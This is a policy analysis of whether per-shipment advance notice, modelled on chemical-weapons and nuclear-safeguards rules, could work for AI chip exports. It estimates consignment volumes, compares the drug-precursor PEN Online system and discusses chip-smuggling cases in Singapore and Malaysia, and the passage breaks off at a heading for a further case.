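# Advance Notice of AI Chip Shipments: Whether a Rule for Rare Materials Can Scale to Mass-Market Hardware

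## Advance notice for chemicals and nuclear material, and the case against copying it for AI chips

Advance notice of a shipment is a message that reaches an authority before the goods leave. It is not in itself a request for permission. Two international regimes use it for dangerous materials: the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997, and nuclear safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

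In recent years, researchers have proposed that governments track AI chips (also called AI accelerators), the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models. One way would be to copy the treaty rule and have sellers announce each shipment before it leaves. The obvious objection is that the treaties cover rare materials that few people trade, whereas AI chips are made by the million and travel as ordinary freight.

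### The chemical rule

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 is the strictest. It includes nerve and blister agents, which, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, have very few peaceful uses. A state may produce no more than one tonne of these chemicals in a year and hold no more than one tonne at any time, as the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains. (The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, is the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty.)

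The treaty text that the OPCW publishes allows a state to send a Schedule 1 chemical only to another member of the treaty, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The recipient may not pass it on to a third state. Both states must notify the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, at least 30 days before the transfer, whatever the quantity. The one exception is for saxitoxin, a poison that some marine algae produce. States may transfer 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes without giving 30 days' notice, but they must still notify the Secretariat by the time of the transfer.

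Within 90 days of the end of each year, each state also declares every Schedule 1 transfer from that year, with the quantity, recipient and purpose. A transfer that follows the rules therefore leaves four records, two made before it and two after. The Secretariat can pair the sender's report with the recipient's, which is called matching.

States need information from the companies and laboratories that do the shipping to write such notices, so they require those shippers to report their plans first. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Advance notification and annual report of all exports and imports*, anyone who plans to export or import a Schedule 1 chemical must notify the Commerce Department at least 45 days ahead, which leaves the department about two weeks to forward the notice. The notice gives the chemical's name, structural formula and registry number, the quantity in grams,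 the planned date, the purpose, and the names and street addresses of the exporter and importer. The company sends it by fax, post or courier, and the department replies with the earliest date on which the shipment may go. The company must wait until then, but it is not requesting permission, and any export licence requires a separate application.

The volume of notices is tiny. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 29 Schedule 1 transfers during 2023, declared by 17 states. Both sender and recipient had notified and declared 28 of them, and only the recipient had done so for the other. That makes 57 notices worldwide in a year, or about one a week, which is few enough to handle by fax and post.

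The matching rate of 28 out of 29 supports less than it seems to, because the trade is so small that a clerk could chase every gap by telephone, and because the rate leaves out any transfer that both states failed to report. The rule also has not had to cope with growth in trade. When members added new chemicals to Schedule 1 in 2019, including Novichok nerve agents, the duty to notify extended to them automatically from 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). But these chemicals had no mass market. For the widely traded chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3, states send yearly reports instead of advance notice.

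### The nuclear rule

The nuclear rule had to deal with a real industry from the start, and it is structured differently. It appears in paragraphs 91 to 97 of INFCIRC/153, which cover international transfers. INFCIRC/153 is the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

An exporting state must notify the agency of any planned transfer of more than one "effective kilogram". The notice is due after the contracts are in place and normally at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping, so the agency usually has somewhat more than two weeks' warning before the material leaves. Shipments to the same country within three months count together, so a state cannot avoid giving notice by splitting a larger delivery into parts of one effective kilogram or less.

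The effective kilogram is a unit of weight adjusted for how useful the material would be in a weapon. For plutonium, it is the ordinary weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, which is the share of the uranium made up of fissile isotopes. Each kilogram of fuel enriched to 4% counts as 0.04² = 0.0016 effective kilograms, so a shipment reaches the threshold at 625 kilograms. Below 1%, fixed multipliers apply.

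| Material | Mass equal to one effective kilogram |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | about 1.2 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 25 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4% | 625 kg |
| Natural uranium (about 0.7%) | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium (0.5% or less) and thorium | 20 tonnes |

The export notice identifies the material, the part of the nuclear site it comes from and the country of destination, and if possible gives the material's expected quantity and composition. It also gives the dates and places of packing, the approximate dates of dispatch and arrival, and the point at which the recipient state takes responsibility. The importing state must give notice as far ahead as possible, and no later than the day it takes responsibility. Its notice must say where the material will be delivered and when the state plans to unpack it. Countries that the material only passes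 through have no duty to give notice. The notices let inspectors check the material at either end, but the agency may not delay shipment or unpacking to do so.

The IAEA (2016), in a guide for national authorities, explains that the rule covers only material pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, which leaves out most of what comes from mines. Some states send notices for that material anyway, and the agency finds them useful. The guide also advises states to tell the agency when they postpone or cancel an export. Otherwise the agency will probably write to ask why the shipment never appeared in the accounts. Unlike reports filed after a shipment, advance notices have to be corrected when plans change. Dates for commercial freight often slip, so corrections could make up a large share of the messages in a system that covered it.

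The model agreement did not cover states with nuclear weapons, but in July 1974 the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States volunteered to supply information on their nuclear exports and imports, according to the IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material*. A later IAEA addendum lists what a notice contains when the export goes to a state without nuclear weapons and, again, exceeds one effective kilogram. The notice names the countries involved, the firm that prepares the material, the firm that receives it and, if the material passes through a second country for processing, the firm at the end of the chain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Circumstances requiring advance notification* requires American companies themselves to write to the commission before such a shipment.

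Anyone who wants to copy "the treaty rule" for AI chips therefore has to choose between the chemical rule and the nuclear one. The chemical rule would require notice even for a single processor sent abroad by courier. The nuclear rule exempts shipments below a threshold quantity, which is weighted by how dangerous the material is. A chip rule could weight quantity by total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing speed that the United States uses in its export rules to decide which chips to control. The sheer number of chips is a much stronger objection to the chemical model than to the nuclear one.

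### AI chips and proposals to report their transfers

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre processors for AI work. Many descend from graphics processors, which researchers began using to train AI systems around 2010. Developers of the largest models link thousands of these chips into one machine.

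Governments care where AI chips go because knowing who holds large numbers of them gives a fair idea of who could build the most capable AI systems. A chip is a physical object that can be counted and that only one user can have at a time, unlike data or an algorithm, which anyone can copy at no cost. Only a handful of companies can make these chips. The United States also forbids the sale of advanced chips to some buyers, which creates a motive for diversion, the movement of goods to a user or place other than the one declared or permitted.

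Sastry and colleagues suggest, as one option among several, that policymakers could require chip producers, sellers and resellers to report transfers. The reports would go into a registry of who owns each chip and where it is, kept up to date, which auditors could check for diversion. The proposal draws on work published the year before by Fist and Grunewald and by Shavit. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of their options would be desirable. Before anyone sets up a registry, they also want to know, among other things, how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse it and how far small users could be exempt.

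In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) makes the proposal closest to the nuclear regime, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its first phase would be a registry of transfers. He argues that, at a minimum, reports from six companies would be enough: the chip designer NVIDIA, the manufacturer TSMC, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He thinks the chip trade may be easier to monitor than the nuclear one. Each type of equipment on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in chip production have one to three. The most advanced AI chips also make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

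These figures cover makers but not buyers, and a few factories can supply thousands of customers through several layers of middlemen. Belfield also wants resellers to file reports, but the six-company minimum would leave them out, and chips are presumably diverted more often from resellers than from Microsoft.

Both proposals call for reports of transfers, but neither requires those reports to reach the registry before dispatch. Advance notice is a stronger demand that adds time pressure for both the sender and whoever reads the notice, and that extra burden needs to be justified.

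### The argument in six premises

The case against per-shipment advance notice for AI chips runs as follows.

1. AI chips move in vastly greater numbers than Schedule 1 chemicals or nuclear material.
2. Filing a notice for each shipment would cost too much.
3. Nobody could make use of so many notices.
4. The notices would expose business secrets.
5. The notices would help thieves.
6. Coarser reporting would give most of the benefit.

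Therefore governments should not carry per-shipment advance notice over from the treaties to AI chips.

Belfield expected that a single data centre for the largest training run possible by 2030 would use tens of millions of chips, measured in units of NVIDIA's H100. That is far more than 57 notices a year, but each notice covers a consignment: goods that go together from one sender to one recipient under one set of transport documents, however many chips are inside. The nuclear rule works the same way, since several tonnes of reactor fuel in one delivery need one notice. The number of notices could be thousands of times smaller than the number of chips if most AI chips travel in large lots to large buyers, but not if they are sold through resellers a few at a time. Premise 1 is therefore true of chips but unsettled for consignments, and only consignments matter for the premises about cost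 and capacity.

Higher volume also strains the capacity of the national or international authority that receives the notices more than it strains the budgets of the companies that send them. A company that sends ten times as many notices because it sells ten times as much spends no more per sale, and software may make each notice cheaper. But the authority has to review notices before the shipments leave. If nobody has looked at a notice by the time the aircraft takes off, it is little more useful than a report filed the following week.

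Even one notice can reveal commercial secrets or help a thief. The American form for Schedule 1 chemicals requires the planned date, the quantity and the street addresses of both parties. From the same form for a pallet of AI chips, a competitor would learn who is expanding, and a thief would learn when and where to wait. Sastry and colleagues raise a related fear about government files on how much computing power each developer uses, which they call "a uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage". A central file of chip buyers would attract some of the same attention, though they were not writing about shipping notices.

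Premise 6 is different because it compares advance notice with its alternatives. These include the periodic report, a summary of transfers filed after the fact, for example each quarter, and the grouped notice, which covers a series of shipments between the same parties over a set period. A registry could also serve some of the same purpose, perhaps with location verification, a technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. Belfield gives the premise some support by arguing that random audits of a registry would probably be enough to catch diversion, because a data centre for the largest training runs needs so many chips that nobody has to check every one. However, audits and quarterly summaries cannot warn anyone before the goods have gone. The strength of premise 6 therefore depends on what an authority could do with that warning.

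The conclusion does not need all six premises. If filing were ruinously expensive, premise 2 would be enough by itself. If the burdens were modest, the conclusion would depend on premise 6, since even a modest burden is unjustified when it achieves almost nothing. Defending advance notice is harder, because it requires showing both that the burdens are tolerable at the real number of consignments and that early warning adds something that coarser reports lack.

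Whether the rule can "scale" is a narrower matter than whether it is worth having. A notice rule scales if it meets three conditions at the volume of the actual trade:

- **Bearable cost.** The paperwork and any waiting add little to the price and delivery time of the goods.
- **Usable information.** The receiving body can sort the notices, match them and act on them while action still makes a difference.
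- **Safe handling.** The contents do not reach competitors, hostile states or thieves more easily than they already do through invoices, customs forms and freight bookings.

A rule must meet all of these conditions to scale. Even inexpensive notices waste money if nobody reads them. Premises 2 to 5 are claims that one or more of the conditions are not met, and premise 1 is the volume at which to test them. Premise 6 could be true even if the rule scaled perfectly.

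## How many shipments there are

Anyone testing the first premise could count chips, servers, racks or consignments. A server is a computer that holds several chips, typically eight in systems built around NVIDIA's H100. A rack is a cabinet of computing equipment that works as one machine, and NVIDIA's current design holds 72 chips. A consignment may contain a single card or twenty racks. The totals can therefore differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and most published estimates of the trade are counts of chips.

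A notice form would need to define "chip." In late 2025 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors outside China. According to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, he was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each package separately, so buyers had received three million packages. Without a definition, the sender's and recipient's counts for the same pallet could differ by a factor of two.

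### Chips sold so far and chips sold each year

By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, about half of them NVIDIA's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, gives a more exact figure of 20.2 million. This is a running total of sales, so it differs somewhat from the number of chips in service. The database behind it, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, leaves out smaller makers and does not subtract retired chips. Its data start in 2022 for NVIDIA and later for the others. In most of its uncertainty ranges, the high end is about twice the low end.

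A notice rule applies more to new sales than to this stock, because a chip already in a data centre produces no notice unless somebody moves it. Koopmanschap and Barten treat finding existing chips and tracking new ones as separate problems.

The best starting point for yearly sales is Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, which estimates units by model and quarter. Its figures for the first nine months of 2025 add up to about 7.7 million chips, including 1.4 million of Amazon's Trainium2. That Trainium2 figure is too high. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate of all Trainium2 shipments in March 2026 from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Reducing the 2025 Trainium2 figure in the same proportion lowers the nine-month total to about 7.1 million chips, or about 9.4 million a year. Ten million a year is therefore a fair round number for 2025, though probably low for 2026.

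The number of chips grows much more slowly than the computing power they supply. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity doubles every nine months, but much of that growth comes from more powerful chips. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show that designers shipped about a fifth more chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, with nearly three times the total computing power. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% in number and doubled in computing power. The number of notices would depend on the number of boxes shipped, so a forecast based on computing power would greatly overstate how many there would be.

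### From the wafer to the data centre

The chip's designer first shares a design file with the factory, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. TSMC manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, on silicon wafers 30 centimetres across. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in one package.

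Parts cross borders before the package is finished, but none is yet a working AI chip, so a notice rule would naturally begin with the finished package. Koopmanschap and Barten would start tracking chips earlier, at fabrication. That would add few consignments, since nearly all of them would come from one manufacturer.

The chips next go to a company that builds servers. NVIDIA sells some complete servers, but firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a server assembler. A notice from NVIDIA might therefore name an assembler without showing where the chips will end up. Google buys its chips from Broadcom, which orders them from TSMC.

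Server assembly has recently added a country to the route. S&P Global (2026) puts Mexico's imports of computer servers from Taiwan at $28.4 billion. In the first five months of 2026 Mexico exported $46.9 billion of servers to the United States, just behind Taiwan, as reported in Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026). Some hardware presumably leaves Taiwan as a partly finished system, becomes a full rack in Mexico and then crosses a second border. A plausible route for a chip bound for an American data centre looks like this:

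| Leg | Where | Crosses a border? | Changes owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging plant to server assembler | Within Taiwan, or Taiwan to another country | Sometimes | Usually: the designer sells to the assembler |
| Server assembler to rack integrator | Taiwan to Mexico | Yes on this route | Only if a different company does the integration |
| Rack integrator to data centre | Mexico to the United States | Yes | Usually: the data centre's owner takes over |

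The treaty rules cover transfers between states, so copying them would require notice for two or three legs of this route. A rule based on changes of owner would also apply to two or three legs, but the two rules would not cover all the same chips. Huawei, whose chips made up roughly 6% of the 2025 total, manufactures outside the TSMC chain, and a rule based on transfers between states would not cover any of its chips that stay in China.

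### From chips to consignments

The number of notices follows from four inputs:

notices per year = chips per year ÷ chips per rack ÷ racks per consignment × notifiable legs

The example below is illustrative. The figure of 10 million chips a year comes from the sales estimates above. Racks of 72 chips are the most common arrangement for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and NVIDIA has kept that number for the next generation, Vera Rubin. The 10 to 20 racks per consignment and the three notifiable legs are assumptions. Three is the most legs that the route above would produce.

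Ten million chips fill about 139,000 racks. At 10 to 20 racks per consignment, that is 7,000 to 14,000 consignments. With one notice for each of three legs, they would require about 21,000 to 42,000 notices. If both the sender and the recipient had to give notice, as under the chemical rule, the total would be 42,000 to 83,000.

Lot size is the input that matters most and has the least evidence. The table shows how many shipments 10 million chips would make at different lot sizes.

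| How the chips travel | Units per year | Consignments per leg | Notices over three legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks, 20 at a time | 139,000 | 7,000 | 21,000 |
| Racks, 10 at a time | 139,000 | 14,000 | 42,000 |
| Racks, one at a time | 139,000 | 139,000 | 417,000 |
| Eight-chip servers, 10 at a time | 1.25 million | 125,000 | 375,000 |
| Eight-chip servers, one at a time | 1.25 million | 1.25 million | 3.75 million |

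The calculation also simplifies the first leg, when chips have not yet been built into racks and leave the packaging plant as loose packages or boards. These lots are presumably at least as large as later ones, because a few assemblers buy in bulk. If so, assuming three equal legs overstates the total.

Estimates of actual rack shipments are similar. Morgan Stanley expected 27,300 of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks to ship in 2025 and 70,000 to 80,000 in 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025). With the same lot sizes, the 2026 racks would make 3,500 to 8,000 consignments and require 10,500 to 24,000 notices over three legs. Huang gave a higher figure in March 2026, putting his suppliers' capacity at "thousands per week" (Grande AI Hub Digest, 2026). Even 2,000 a week would be only 104,000 racks a year.

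Besides NVIDIA's racks, the market includes servers with custom chips, such as those Google and Amazon design for themselves. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects these servers to make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. The cloud companies are building racks around these chips too, and TrendForce projects that Google's demand for TPUs will rise by nearly 80% in 2026. These racks may not hold 72 chips each, but buyers this large have good reason to take delivery in bulk.

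Trade figures allow a rough check on one leg, from Mexico to the United States. Mexico sent $46.9 billion of servers along it in five months. Epoch AI cites an HSBC estimate of $3 million for a rack of NVIDIA's GB300 systems. If all of those servers had been such racks, there would have been about 15,600 of them, or roughly 100 a day. In lots of 10 to 20, that is 5 to 10 consignments a day on one of the busiest routes in the trade. Some of the servers were surely cheaper machines in smaller lots, so there were probably fewer racks and may have been more consignments.

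At the scale of one project, a data centre with 100,000 chips needs about 1,400 racks, which would arrive in 70 to 140 consignments.

Premise 1 is therefore still true if we count consignments rather than chips, but the gap is far smaller. Ten million chips a year is about 345,000 times the 29 Schedule 1 transfers of 2023, while the 21,000 to 42,000 chip transfers in the example are roughly 700 to 1,400 times that number. At the low end, with one notice per transfer, the authority would receive about 57 notices a day, as many as the chemical regime received in all of 2023. Fax and post could not handle that many, but it is a modest number for an electronic system.

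### A few small buyers can outnumber the large ones

The low totals depend on nearly all chips travelling in large lots. Suppose 9 million of the 10 million chips ship in racks, ten racks per consignment, and the other million ship in eight-chip servers, two servers per consignment. The 9 million would fill 125,000 racks and make 12,500 consignments, while the other million would fill 125,000 servers and make 62,500, so a tenth of the chips would account for five-sixths of the consignments.

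It is hard to say how many chips move this way, but ownership data give some indication. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to particular companies. It assigned another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million, about a sixth of the total, belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Some of these owners probably buy by the rack. In a pessimistic but not absurd case, none of them do, and a sixth of each year's 10 million chips ship as single eight-chip servers. The last leg alone would then produce about 208,000 consignments a year.

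Chips increasingly ship in larger units. Buyers commonly install the H100 and its successor, the H200, eight to a server. Shipments of these two chips fell from about 790,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to about 127,000 a year later, as Blackwell, which comes mostly in racks, replaced them. Smaller servers have not disappeared, however. The 27,300 racks that Morgan Stanley expected for 2025 would hold just under 2 million chips, but Epoch AI estimates that about 2.3 million Blackwell chips had shipped by late October of that year. Some of the difference is probably stock waiting at assemblers, and the rest may well have gone into smaller machines.

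The volume of notices thus depends less on how many chips TSMC makes than on how a rule treats the smallest sales.

### What the nuclear comparison leaves out

There are more nuclear shipments than the few thousand a year that people sometimes quote when contrasting nuclear material with chips. States must notify the IAEA in advance only of shipments above one effective kilogram, and they report far more transfers afterward, in the accounts they keep for the agency.

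Counting only advance notices therefore understates the size of the nuclear system, while counting all transfer reports wrongly suggests that inspectors must review every transfer before it happens. A rule on chip notices should be compared with the advance notices. The later accounts are closer to what a chip registry would collect. It would also be unfair to compare a count of every single-server sale with a nuclear figure that omits small lots.

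### What counts as a shipment

The estimates so far cover shipments of new data-centre chips from the factory to their first owner. Several other kinds of movement could add far more shipments than that if a rule included them.

Most NVIDIA AI chips run in servers, but some customers buy individual cards, and a rule with no minimum quantity would cover each one. Epoch AI treats sales of NVIDIA's L40, a weaker data-centre processor, as zero for lack of information, but a legal rule would have to state whether it covers the L40.

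**Gaming processors.** Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its counts, although some AI practitioners use them. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude consumer processors, and leave open whether large numbers of them could be used to break an agreement. The data-centre division has brought in more than 80% of NVIDIA's revenue since 2024, leaving less than a fifth for gaming cards and everything else. But gaming cards are much cheaper than data-centre chips and people buy them one at a time, so they could easily make up most shipments. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale and non-AI computing from regulation, partly to protect privacy. The number of parcels is another reason to exempt gaming cards from a notice rule, at least until somebody shows that clusters of them can be used for what the rule is meant to prevent.

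**Second-hand sales.** Developers stop using AI chips to train frontier models long before the chips stop working. Epoch AI found that, for designs since NVIDIA's V100, the last frontier model trained on a chip was published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. The H100 began shipping in late 2022 and is reaching that age now. NVIDIA had sold about four million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025. If owners resold a tenth of them in one year, eight at a time, there would be 50,000 consignments, several times the number of bulk deliveries from the factories. There would also be far more sellers than the six companies in Belfield's minimum registry. Leaving these sales out would keep the system small, but buyers could then avoid notice by buying used chips.

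**Repairs and returns.** Owners send failed chips back to the maker or a repair shop and receive replacements. If 1% of 20 million chips failed each year and each travelled alone, there would be 200,000 returns and as many replacements. The 1% is an assumption, but even a much lower rate would produce more shipments than the racks do. A like-for-like replacement leaves the owner with the same computing power, so there is little reason to announce it in advance. An exemption would still need some later check that the returned chip arrived, because otherwise someone could move working chips out of a data centre by labelling them "for repair".

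The large cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and the American ones often build data centres abroad. When one of them moves racks between its sites in different countries, the chips cross a border but keep the same owner, so the move would be covered by a rule based on borders but not by one based on ownership. Neither rule would apply to a move across town, and the treaties don't cover such moves either. That is tolerable for a rule about which countries hold chips, but not for a registry that records which building they are in.

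**Changes of user or owner without movement.** OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies. A new tenant can take over thousands of chips without anyone moving them. NVIDIA's cloud division runs mostly on hardware that NVIDIA sold to others and then rented back. Advance notice of shipments would not reveal either arrangement, however low the threshold.

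## What warning before a shipment achieves

People use the word "notification" for several rules that differ in when the authority hears about a transfer and whether the goods can move before it answers.

| Rule | When the authority hears | Do the goods wait for permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Before dispatch | No, though there may be a fixed waiting period |
| Consent | Before dispatch | Yes, from the importing state |
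| Licence | Before dispatch | Yes, from the government whose export rules apply |
| After-the-fact report | Days to a year after the transfer | No |

China requires something close to consent for exports of certain chemicals used to make illicit drugs. Exporters need a letter of non-objection before sending these chemicals to some countries, according to the International Narcotics Control Board's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025). The United States requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to China.

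One detailed proposal for a "notification requirement" on AI chips would have owners report transfers after they happen. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) drafted a rule that would give the owner until the end of the following month to tell the US Commerce Department about a transfer. Aransfer on 1 May, for example, would have to be reported by 30 June. The report would list every chip's serial number, the new owner and whoever runs the new site.

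### What an authority can do with an early warning

Under paragraphs 93 and 96 of the IAEA's model agreement, advance notice gives inspectors time to reach nuclear material. Before an export leaves, they can identify the material, measure it if possible and seal it. The seal shows whether anyone opened the container on the way.

A warning can also give the importing state time to object. Officials there may know that the buyer does not exist or has ordered far more than it could use. An objection helps only if the exporting state is willing to hold the goods.

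Even if nobody objects to a shipment, an inspector who knows the delivery date can go and see whether the goods arrived. Reports filed after a shipment allow the same visit, but later.

Deterrence is harder to measure. A named person must state in the notice where the goods are going, and the law can make a false statement a crime in itself. Smugglers also have to worry that someone will turn up to check, though they will worry less once they learn that nobody reads the notices.

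### How governments use advance notice for drug chemicals

Precursors are chemicals used to make illegal drugs, but many also have lawful uses. Pseudoephedrine, for example, is used in cold medicine as well as methamphetamine. The precursor trade is therefore a better comparison for AI chips than the trade in nerve agents, because most buyers are ordinary companies and the authorities are looking for the few that are not.

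The legal basis is article 12, paragraph 10(a), of the United Nations drug trafficking convention of 1988. A government may ask to hear about shipments of listed precursors before they leave for its territory, and exporting countries must then tell it. By November 2024, 122 governments had asked. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the UN drug treaties from Vienna, has run an online system for these notices since March 2006. It is called PEN Online, short for Pre-Export Notification Online, and works as follows:

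1. The exporter tells its own national authority what it plans to ship, because companies cannot use the system themselves.
2. That authority sends a notice through PEN Online to the authority in the importing country.
3. The importing authority opens the notice and considers whether the buyer and the quantity make sense.
4. It accepts the shipment or objects. After an objection, the authorities can suspend the shipment while they investigate, or stop it altogether.

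The Board also monitors the notices. Governments send it estimates of their countries' legitimate annual need for four stimulant precursors, and it asks questions when the announced shipments approach or exceed that amount. But more than 45 countries and territories had let their estimates go out of date, a few for over ten years.

In 2025, governments used PEN Online to monitor more than 34,000 planned shipments, according to UN News' *UN drug alert stops shipment*. The Board counted about 34,400 notices in the year to 1 November 2024, from 65 exporting countries and territories. That count falls within the earlier estimate of 21,000 to 42,000 notices a year for AI chips shipped in lots of 10 to 20 racks. Governments therefore already handle that many advance notices in another trade, though well over a hundred national authorities share the work of reading them.

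The International Narcotics Control Board's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), a set of conference slides, gives a lower figure for 2024, nearly 28,000 shipments. Some announced shipments presumably never left, and the two counts may cover different twelve-month periods. The slides also show that authorities had viewed 85% of the roughly 500,000 notices sent since 2006, leaving about 75,000 unopened. The Board is particularly concerned about Africa, where some authorities do not check the system regularly.

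Importing authorities objected to about 2,750 notices, or 8%, in the year to November 2024, up from 5% the year before. Most of these objections were administrative, and most of the shipments later went ahead when no evidence of a crime emerged. The objection rate is therefore a poor measure of how many traffickers the system catches.

Advance notice does stop some shipments. UN News reported that in March 2025 authorities used a notice to stop three tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone, enough to make between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl. The chemical had been under international control only since 3 December 2024, so the listing had an effect within four months.

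In another case, the goods left their declared route despite a notice. France announced a shipment to Libya of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, both in raw form. The Board found the shipment suspicious and held online meetings with the countries involved. It now believes the chemicals were diverted inside the European Union. The notice gave investigators a place to start, but nobody was present to see where the chemicals went.

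Since October 2022, governments have also been able to send voluntary notices for chemicals outside the treaty lists through PEN Online Light, a sister system. Many cover ordinary industrial chemicals such as caustic soda and acetic acid. Fifteen exporting governments sent almost 1,700 voluntary notices in about two years, and importing governments objected to roughly 13%. Some governments will evidently send notices without a treaty duty, but the total is a small fraction of the number sent under the treaty.

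### Which of these uses carry over to chips

A drug laboratory can use up precursors soon after they arrive, leaving nothing to find. But chips last for years and have serial numbers, so an official who learns in July about a delivery in May can still ask to see them. This is the best argument that a report after delivery would be enough.

However, learning that chips have gone does not bring them back. Grunewald and Fist note that Chinese law and an agreement between the two countries reportedly prevent the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, from investigating inside China. Press accounts they collected suggest that buyers in China waited weeks rather than months for smuggled chips in 2024. A buyer in a third country could fly chips onward within days, so a report due one to two months after a transfer could easily arrive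 when the chips were already running in a Chinese data centre.

Sealing and measuring are much less useful for chips than for nuclear material. Inspectors measure uranium because they cannot tell its quantity or enrichment from outside the container, whereas chips come in standard models that anyone can count. A seal also protects goods only until delivery, since an honest buyer has to break it to install the server. Someone also has to travel to a crate to seal it, and BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia when Grunewald and Fist were writing.

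How much the right to object achieves depends on what the importing state wants. A government that asks for precursor notices wants to keep traffickers from using its territory. A government in Southeast Asia may welcome the business that AI servers bring, and it has less reason to enforce American export rules. The importing government would also need some measure of a normal order, similar to the yearly estimates for precursors. It might use the electricity supply of the buyer's data centre, because a company with two megawatts of power could not run 10,000 chips.

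Shipment records of either kind would show where chips physically go, which sales figures do not. Grunewald and Fist point out that Singapore accounted for 18% of NVIDIA's revenue in 2024 and treat this as a sign that many of the chips were bound for China. But according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), a Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of NVIDIA's revenue. The rest of Singapore's share was billed to companies there and shipped elsewhere. Some of it may still have gone to China, but the billing figure is weak evidence that it did.

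Checking on arrival is the use of advance notice that carries over best to AI chips, because it can be done in the short time between delivery and re-export. It still requires an inspector, and the documented smuggling cases suggest that one visit may not be enough.

### The Singapore server case

In February 2025, the Singapore Police Force (2025) announced charges against three men for defrauding server suppliers. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. The allegations concern purchases from Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. According to the Singapore Police Force (2026), three officers of Aperia, a local group of companies, falsely told these suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. Chua (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case* that the servers went to Singapore and then to Malaysia. Singapore's authorities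 suspected that Malaysia might not be the final destination.

If Dell had sent a notice before each delivery, the notice would have named Aperia as the recipient, and Aperia would have confirmed it. The two records would have matched, but Dell would have been honestly mistaken about where the servers would end up.

An honest notice from Aperia before it passed the servers on would have exposed the scheme by contradicting what Aperia had told the suppliers, so Aperia would presumably have sent a false notice or none. Officials could then have discovered the problem only by visiting Aperia and finding the servers gone, or by receiving a notice from the next buyer that matched none from Aperia.

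The latest charges concern 917 servers that two other companies allegedly acquired from Aperia in 41 transactions, an average of about 22 per transaction. If both the buyers and the seller were in Singapore, only a rule on changes of ownership would have covered these sales.

The investigation began with an anonymous tip. According to AsiaOne, Singapore later sought information about Super Micro's side of the trade to check against other information. Matched reports from suppliers and buyers would have made that check easier, whether they were filed before or after the shipments.

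### A shell company in Malaysia

Grunewald and Fist summarise a case that the news site The Information reconstructed from procurement documents and interviews with smugglers. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100 chips for $120 million through a Malaysian broker. The broker helped the buyer set up a shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre in case NVIDIA sent inspectors. The chips went to China some weeks later.

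Advance notice could have made more difference here than in the Singapore case. Someone reading the notice would have seen that $120 million of hardware was about to go to a company with no history, and could have asked the supplier to wait while somebody looked into the buyer. An inspector who came on delivery day would have found everything in order, because the chips were in the data centre, and only a later visit would have caught the smugglers.

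### The $2.5 billion case in the United States

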